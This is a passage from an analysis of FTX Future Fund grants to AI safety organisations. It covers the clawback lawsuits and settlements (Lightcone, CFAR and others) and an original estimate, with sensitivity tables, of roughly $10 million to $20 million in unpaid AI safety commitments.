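The debtors sued Lightcone and CFAR on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists Alameda and North Dimension among the companies that sued, and section 548 as a basis for the claim. The lawsuit had been in preparation for some time. Cleary cites an August 2023 memo on CFAR by Nardello, an investigations firm that the debtors' lawyers used. Nardello had written another memo, on the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures, eight days before that.

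Before the suit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, most of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The debtors rejected the offer and made no counter-offer, according to Habryka. When a forum user asked why Lightcone had not returned the money, as Effective Ventures had, Habryka replied that Lightcone had already spent or contractually committed the grants by the time FTX's fraud became clear. Lightcone was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023, and Open Philanthropy had declined to fund a repayment.

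The case was over by late 2024, when Habryka published the fundraising appeal *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15% of the original amount on legal fees. If the grants came to about $3.9 million, Lightcone returned roughly $2 million and spent about $600,000 on legal fees.

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, and an organisation called SFC provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Most of it was an advance on future donations. Tallinn would halve his donations to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. Repaying part of a grant that Lightcone had spent in 2022 thus reduced its income several years later.

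### Returned money by recipient

The list below shows the known repayments by AI safety groups and by groups that passed money on to the field. If a recipient did not separate Future Fund money from money from other parts of FTX, the amount paid includes both.

| Recipient | Paid by FTX | Returned to the estate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (US) | $22.5M in 2022; $2.7M in 2018 and 2019 | $22.5M | Settled |
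| Effective Ventures (UK) | $4.2M in 2022 | $4.2M | Settled |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | None reported | No outcome reported |
| Lightcone, through CFAR | About $3.9M | About half | Settled after a lawsuit |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | All except legal and administrative costs | Returned voluntarily |
| BERI | Not published | All | Settled |

The unpaid total should exclude all returned money. If the fund still owed Lightcone part of its October grant, that part counts as an unpaid commitment regardless of what happened in court.

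The $70 million that the debtors collected came from donations across the whole FTX Group, and several large recipients, including Lightcone, kept or had already spent part of their money. Grantees therefore didn't lose everything the fund had promised, even though adding the $70 million to the $90 million that Bloomberg's source said went unpaid gives $160 million, the same as the fund's September total for commitments.

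### The November 2024 deadline and later cases

The debtors had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring clawback suits, and they filed more than thirty cases of various kinds within a few days in November 2024. White listed several against recipients of charitable money in *Not just one bad apple*. Nonlinear, a non-profit that White thought had since turned to AI safety, had received about $570,000, and the Goodly Institute had received $680,000 to build AI tools for decision-making. The suits also covered $1.2 million given to SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and $508,000 given for a charity programme run by Manifold Markets.

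The Goodly figure is one of the few that can be compared with the fund's list, because the institute appears to be the non-profit behind Public Editor, for which the fund had listed $500,000. If so, FTX paid at least $180,000 more than the listed amount, and probably paid the listed grant in full. The extra money might have come from a later Future Fund grant or another part of FTX.

White's article does not mention a suit against the Center for AI Safety. The deadline for suing makes a later one unlikely, though not impossible. Molly's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees should be safe unless the debtors had already sued them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. A demand letter did not extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that foreign laws might allow more time, such as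 six years in New Zealand, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel over a fairly small grant.

Another recipient of a small grant waited until the deadline passed, then donated the full amount to charities that help people in poverty. That money does not count as returned because none of it went to FTX's creditors.

The FTX Recovery Trust has since taken over litigation from the debtors. It is the plaintiff in a 2024 case against Genesis Block, a trading firm linked to FTX, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Denying Motion by Defendant Leslie Tam*. In January 2026, Cryptonewz (2026) reported that the estate was still trying to recover money that had left FTX before the collapse. The suit it described sought about $1 billion from Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin mining company, and named no charities. It is unclear how the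 suits against Nonlinear and the Goodly Institute ended.

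## Calculating the unpaid amount for AI safety

The Future Fund probably left between $10 million and $20 million of its AI safety commitments unpaid, with a best single estimate of about $14 million. Nobody seems to have published a figure, so these estimates are original calculations from public numbers, some of which are weak. One of the most important inputs, the $90 million unpaid across the whole fund, comes from a single anonymous person.

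### The formula and the base case

The simplest estimate assumes that AI safety grants went unpaid at the same rate as the fund's other grants:

AI shortfall = AI safety commitments × (total unpaid ÷ total committed)

The base case puts AI safety commitments at $32 million, an estimate from the Effective Altruism Forum that covers the period up to 1 August 2022. The calculation uses $90 million for the total unpaid, a figure from Bloomberg's source. The total committed could be anywhere from $160 million to $210 million, depending mainly on how the fund counted regrants. The table also shows results for the staff's June figure of $20 million and for the broad count of $40 million, which includes intermediaries and projects only partly about AI.

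| Total committed | Share unpaid | AI commitments of $20M | AI commitments of $32M | AI commitments of $40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160M | 56% | $11M | $18M | $22M |
| $180M | 50% | $10M | $16M | $20M |
| $190M | 47% | $9M | $15M | $19M |
| $210M | 43% | $9M | $14M | $17M |

The base case is $16 million, from the row for $180 million, the total that fits both press figures.

The estimate is similar without Bloomberg's source. If the New York Times figure measured payments, 44% to 57% of the fund's commitments were unpaid, which implies a shortfall of $14 million to $18 million for AI safety.

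The $20 million column covers only grants approved by the end of June.

### Whether AI grants went unpaid at the average rate

The fund may have paid a larger share of its AI grants than of its grants overall. The largest known unpaid grant, almost $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, was not specifically for AI. Excluding it lowers the unpaid share from 50% to 46%, and the estimated AI shortfall from $16 million to just under $15 million.

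The FTX Future Fund also gave a larger share of its AI money in smaller grants. Grants of $500,000 or more made up 83% of all the money in the fund's June figures, but about 65% of the AI money. The AI share counts the unnamed $5 million grant and the four large AI safety grants, to Ought, Cornell and two Berkeley professors, that appear in *ftx grants*, a copy of the public lists from July 2022.

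Suppose the fund had paid every grant below $500,000 immediately. All of the $90 million would then have come from larger grants, and about 61% of the money in those would have gone unpaid. The AI shortfall would be:

$32 million × 65% × 61% ≈ $12.5 million

That is probably too generous to the fund, since Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, never received any of his $158,000.

The descriptions in *ftx grants* give little support for another possible reason for a difference, which is that large grants ran for several years. Only two of the AI safety entries mention a period of more than a year: $100,000 for research assistants at Columbia over three years, and $200,000 for a mathematician's salary for one and a half to three years. The descriptions of the four largest AI safety grants and of the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant give no period. Some of the grants described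 as multi-year were in other fields, such as $500,000 for two years of research on economic growth at Brown University.

Six of the AI safety projects, including the ML Safety Scholars summer course and Thomas Kwa's three months of research, were due to last six months or less. The fund had probably paid for most of these by November. But they total only about $709,000, so treating them all as paid would lower the base case by roughly $350,000.

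There is also a reason to think AI grants did worse. Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with 10% for the rest of the fund, and their programme was still running in September. If regrants made up a larger share of the fund's late grants than of its early ones, AI would have made up a disproportionate share of the grants the fund had little time to pay.

### Using known payments instead of the average

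A few recipients' payments are known well enough to exclude from the average. FTX paid the Center for AI Safety at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law, and the Alignment Research Center received all of its $1.25 million. Lightcone received about $3.9 million. These three received about $11.7 million in total, compared with the $13.9 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism did not receive.

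Removing all four recipients from the base case leaves commitments of $154.4 million, of which $76.1 million went unpaid. The unpaid share is 49%, almost the same as before, because the paid and unpaid grants nearly cancel out. What changes is the amount of AI money to which the share applies:

($32 million − $6.5 million − $1.25 million) × 49% ≈ $12 million

Lightcone isn't subtracted here because the broad count adds it separately. The same method gives about $7 million for the June category, if that category included the Alignment Research Center's grant and $5 million for the Center for AI Safety. It gives about $14 million for the broad count, after also subtracting Lightcone's first $2 million and the $750,000 known to have reached the Long-Term Future Fund.

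The least certain part of this calculation is the Center for AI Safety. The $32 million estimate came from the fund's grants database and may not have included the centre's money. If it did not, there is nothing to subtract for the centre, and the shortfall is about $15 million.

The $12 million estimate also depends on how much of Ought's $5 million the fund had paid. The estimate would fall to about $10 million if the fund had paid Ought in full and rise to about $14 million if it had paid nothing.

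### Grants approved after the last count

The $32 million figure covers only the period up to 1 August, more than three months before the bankruptcy. ChainCatcher's totals imply AI commitments of roughly $34 million by 1 September, which would mean about $2 million of new AI grants in August.

A plausible estimate is that the fund committed another $20 million in the last ten weeks, which would raise its total from $160 million to $180 million. If 15% of the new money was for AI, the same share as in June, the fund promised AI projects another $3 million. The calculation below makes the pessimistic assumption that the fund paid none of the late grants before it collapsed.

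Bloomberg's source was presumably describing everything outstanding in November, so the $90 million already includes the late grants, and adding them to the earlier estimate would count them twice. If all $20 million of the late grants went unpaid, only $70 million of the shortfall came from earlier grants. After removing the four known recipients, the unpaid share of those earlier grants is then 42%.

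| AI grants with unknown payments | Committed | Share unpaid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by 1 August | $24.3M | 42% | $10.1M |
| Approved in August | $2.0M | 42% | $0.8M |
| Approved after 1 September | $3.0M | 100% | $3.0M |
| Total | $29.3M | 48% | $13.9M |

This is the source of the $14 million estimate, which rises to about $17 million if the $32 million did not include the Center for AI Safety.

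The AI shortfall depends more on AI's share of the late grants than on their total. If the fund had promised $45 million after 1 September instead of $20 million, the shortfall would be about $13 million, because less of the $90 million would be left for the older grants. If AI's share matched the regrantors' 35%, the fund would have promised AI projects $7 million of the $20 million after 1 September, and the shortfall would be about $18 million. The only large late grant known to be for an AI safety group is Lightcone's $1.5 million in October.

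The low estimate of $10 million assumes that the fund had paid Ought in full and made no AI grants in its last ten weeks. The high estimate of about $19 million assumes that Ought received nothing, that the $32 million did not include the Center for AI Safety, and that the fund promised AI projects $3 million in those ten weeks.

The true figure could in principle fall outside this range. It could be close to zero, or above $30 million if almost every grant with an unknown outcome went unpaid. Either would require AI grants to have been treated very differently from the fund's other grants.

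### Organisations, individuals and regrants

Estimates for particular kinds of recipient are much rougher. They can only cover the named AI safety grants in the July lists, which total $12.2 million.

The named organisations and training programmes had been promised $6.9 million, including $5 million for Ought. If half of the other $1.9 million went unpaid, they lost about $1 million if Ought had been paid and about $6 million if it hadn't, so the midpoint of $3.5 million wouldn't be accurate in either case.

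The Future Fund had promised university researchers about $4 million, so the average rate gives a loss of about $2 million. The true loss depends heavily on how much Cornell received of its $1.5 million, which is more than a third of the promised money.

Other individuals had been promised about $670,000. The student grants missing from the lists might add another $500,000. If these grants went unpaid at the average rate, individuals would have lost about $600,000. The loss could be higher, because the lists also leave out other AI regrants, some of which were probably for individuals. Even twice that amount would be a small part of the total.

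Regrantors had recommended about $11 million of AI grants by mid-June. At the average rate, about $5 million of that would have gone unpaid. Treating Ought separately changes the estimate to $3 million if the fund had paid Ought, or $8 million if it had not. Regrants went to both organisations and individuals, so the regrant figure overlaps with the others and shouldn't be added to them.

No published breakdown shows who was to receive the grants approved after June, so there is no defensible way to separate the AI safety money from the rest. It is also impossible to calculate how much individual researchers lost through intermediaries such as the Long-Term Future Fund.

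### Adding the money that recipients returned

Adding the known amounts that AI safety groups handed back gives:

- unpaid commitments: about $14 million
- unpaid commitments plus returned money: at least $17 million

The difference is about $2 million from Lightcone and $1.25 million, less legal and administrative expenses, from the Alignment Research Center. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did not publish the amount it returned. The July lists show $100,000 for one of its staff and $155,000 for a machine learning competition it was to administer, so it may have returned only a few hundred thousand dollars.

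The total would be about $24 million if the Center for AI Safety had also returned its $6.5 million, but no repayment has been reported.

The $17 million excludes the $26.8 million from Effective Ventures, because its projects did not have to contribute more money to the settlement.

The amount returned also overstates the lasting loss in some cases and understates it in others. Open Philanthropy recommended a $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center, exactly the amount of its FTX grant, though it did not describe this as a replacement. Lightcone had heavy legal costs on top of its repayment. Its annual spending also fell from about $8 million to $3 million, according to its own account, quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. The loss of the Future Fund was only one of several changes in its funding at the time.

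### Comparison with other AI safety funding

The unpaid money equaled roughly a fifth of what other major philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2022. The 2022 total is an estimate based on 2023 spending. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, or about $80 million in all. Funding from the major funds had been growing by an average of about $13 million a year, which suggests a 2022 total of about $67 million, excluding the Future Fund.

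A shortfall of $14 million is 21% of that, and the range of $10 million to $20 million is 15% to 30%. These percentages could easily be off by several points, because Open Philanthropy sometimes makes one large grant for several years of work. In 2021, for example, it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. The $14 million shortfall was more than three times what the Long-Term Future Fund spent on AI safety in 2023.

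### The assumptions that matter most

The table below starts from the $12 million estimate that uses known payments and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower result | Higher result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share unpaid among AI grants with unknown payments | $6.1M (25% unpaid) | $18.2M (75% unpaid) | $12.1M |
| Definition and period of AI commitments | $6.8M (June category) | $14.4M (broad count) | $7.6M |
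| Grants after 1 August | $11.9M (none) | $17.9M (35% of the last $20M for AI) | $6.0M |
| Ought's grant | $9.8M (all paid) | $14.2M (none paid) | $4.4M |
| Total committed by the fund | $10.0M ($210M) | $13.7M ($160M) | $3.7M |
| Center for AI Safety in the $32M estimate | $11.9M (included) | $15.1M (left out) | $3.2M |

The 25% and 75% in the first row are illustrative, because no evidence firmly limits how far AI grants differed from the average. That row affects the estimate most, so payment records from a few large AI recipients would improve it more than a more accurate total for the whole fund. Ought's records alone would remove over $4 million of uncertainty.

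If Bloomberg's source was wrong about the $90 million, the estimate of the AI shortfall would also change. It would rise or fall by about $1.6 million for each $10 million increase or decrease in that figure.
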